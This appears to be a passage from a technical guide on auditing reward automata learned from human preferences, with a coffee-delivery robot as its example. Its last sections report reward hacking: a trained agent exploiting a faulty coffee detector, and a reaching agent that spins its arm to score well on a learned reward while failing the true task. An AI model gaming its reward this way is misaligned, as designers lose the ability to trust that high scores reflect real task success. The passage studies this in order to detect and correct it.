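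It is safer to show people short clips of the moments when the automaton changed node. For each arrow, the reviewer says what happened in the clip and whether it should affect how good the trajectory is or what the robot still has to do. If the detected event didn't happen, that points to a fault in the detector, and if it happened but should have no such effect, that points to a fault in the arrow. Reviewers should answer before they see the event's name, since a word like "coffee" might influence what they think they saw.

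Arrows with few examples need particular attention. In one reward tree, Bewley and colleagues traced a suspiciously high reward to a region with just one step. The low reward for flying below an altitude of 50 had much better support. It came from 30 steps in four trajectories, and in all 49 relevant comparisons the simulated judge had preferred the aircraft that stayed higher. A designer can likewise count the steps and comparisons behind each arrow.

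Reviewers may also benefit from a score for how well an automaton's ranking agrees with people's rankings. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants choosing between reward functions picked one that would improve the agent's behaviour 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% to 95% of the time when they also saw such a score.

### Diagnosing a failed prediction

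A single wrong prediction may not need an explanation. If the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, judges should choose B 27% of the time. When a judge gives an answer that the model considered very unlikely, the designer can look for the cause as follows:

1. Show the pair again to the same judge and to others, with the sides swapped. If the new answers fit the prediction, the first answer was probably a mistake. If each judge gives the same answer every time but the judges disagree with each other, they may want different things.
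2. If the judges still contradict the model, correct the labels of both trajectories by hand and run the automaton on them. If its prediction now fits all the answers, a detector was at fault.
3. If the prediction is still wrong and the corrected label traces are identical, an event is missing.
4. If the corrected traces differ, show the judges other recordings with the same two traces. If they have the same preference again, the automaton has a wrong arrow or a wrong reward. If the preference disappears, something in the original videos that has no label influenced the judges.

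To find a wrong arrow, the designer can cut both trajectories short and add the same ending to each, such as a visit to the office. Under final-node judgements, if the automaton puts the two shortened trajectories in the same node but the judges rate them differently once the ending is added, the automaton has merged two situations that it should keep apart.

Now consider a failed coffee comparison. Robot A delivers a full cup, but the detector misses the coffee. Robot B spills half of its coffee on the way, and the automaton has no event for spills. The label traces are

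A: ⟨{}, {}, {}, {}, {office}⟩

B: ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩

If *done* is worth 1, the other nodes are worth 0 and β = 0.2, the model predicts a probability of 0.993 that the judge will choose B. The judge chooses A. The designer shows the pair to ten more people, and nine also choose A, so the judge's choice was not a mistake.

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) presents a method that helps a reviewer decide which labels to check. It finds every minimal set of positions in a sequence where different labels could change the automaton's result. In A, adding a coffee label at any one of the first four steps would change the result, but changing only the office label would not. In B, removing either the coffee or the office label would change it. The reviewer therefore looks for a missed coffee in four frames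 of A and checks the coffee and office labels in B. In a longer trajectory, it makes sense to start with the frames where the detector gave coffee the highest probability.

The reviewer finds the coffee at A's second step. Both corrected traces now lead to *done*, so the predicted probability is 0.5. This fits the judges' choices better, but if the judges were indifferent, nine or more of the ten would choose A only about 1% of the time. The corrected traces are identical, so an event must also be missing. The judges explain that B spilled the coffee, and the designer can confirm this with two deliveries that differ only in the spill. Correcting only the coffee label would have left an automaton that ignores spills.

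If B had instead gone to the office without coffee, its trace would differ from A's, and judges would also choose the delivery in other recordings with these two traces. If the automaton still ranked A and B equal after the correction, that would suggest a fault in the automaton, probably an arrow that leads from *start* to *done* at the office.

More specific questions may help when judges can't say what is missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) includes a user study of a coffee task in which people answered ten comparisons about a reward that was initially unclear about one feature, either a laptop or a person. The study compared questions with and without an explanation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a real robot arm to test whether such explanations help people give better corrective demonstrations. Both papers study features of a reward, not events in an automaton.

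### Auditing again after training the agent

The first audit applies only to the recorded trajectories, and a trained agent may behave very differently. Suppose one in 200 coffee reports in the recordings came from a tea machine. An audit of 100 reports has a 61% chance of missing every such error. If the trained agent exploits the error and fetches tea on every run, every coffee report will be wrong.

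In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the agent trained on the learned reward also exploited it by spinning its arm very fast instead of reaching for the target. This agent scored 45.0 on the learned reward and −42.7 on the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward scored 3.4 on the learned reward and −5.6 on the true reward.

The designer should therefore record the trained agent and repeat the audit on the agent's trajectories, again sampling reports and silent moments separately and starting with the runs that have the highest rewards. People can also compare those runs with the best of the earlier recordings. If the automaton ranks the agent's runs higher but people consistently prefer the earlier ones, the designer can diagnose those pairs with the procedure above.

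*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) flags a similar mismatch in a different kind of reward model. It counts a case as a mismatch if the predicted utility is at least 0.58, the actual utility is at most 0.42 and the two differ by at least 0.20. A second model learns to recognise such cases while the reward model stays fixed. In the coffee task, a mismatch would be a run that ends with a strong belief in *done* although a person can see that nobody received any coffee.

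If the designer repairs the detector or the automaton and retrains the agent, the agent's behaviour may change, so the new trajectories need an audit too.
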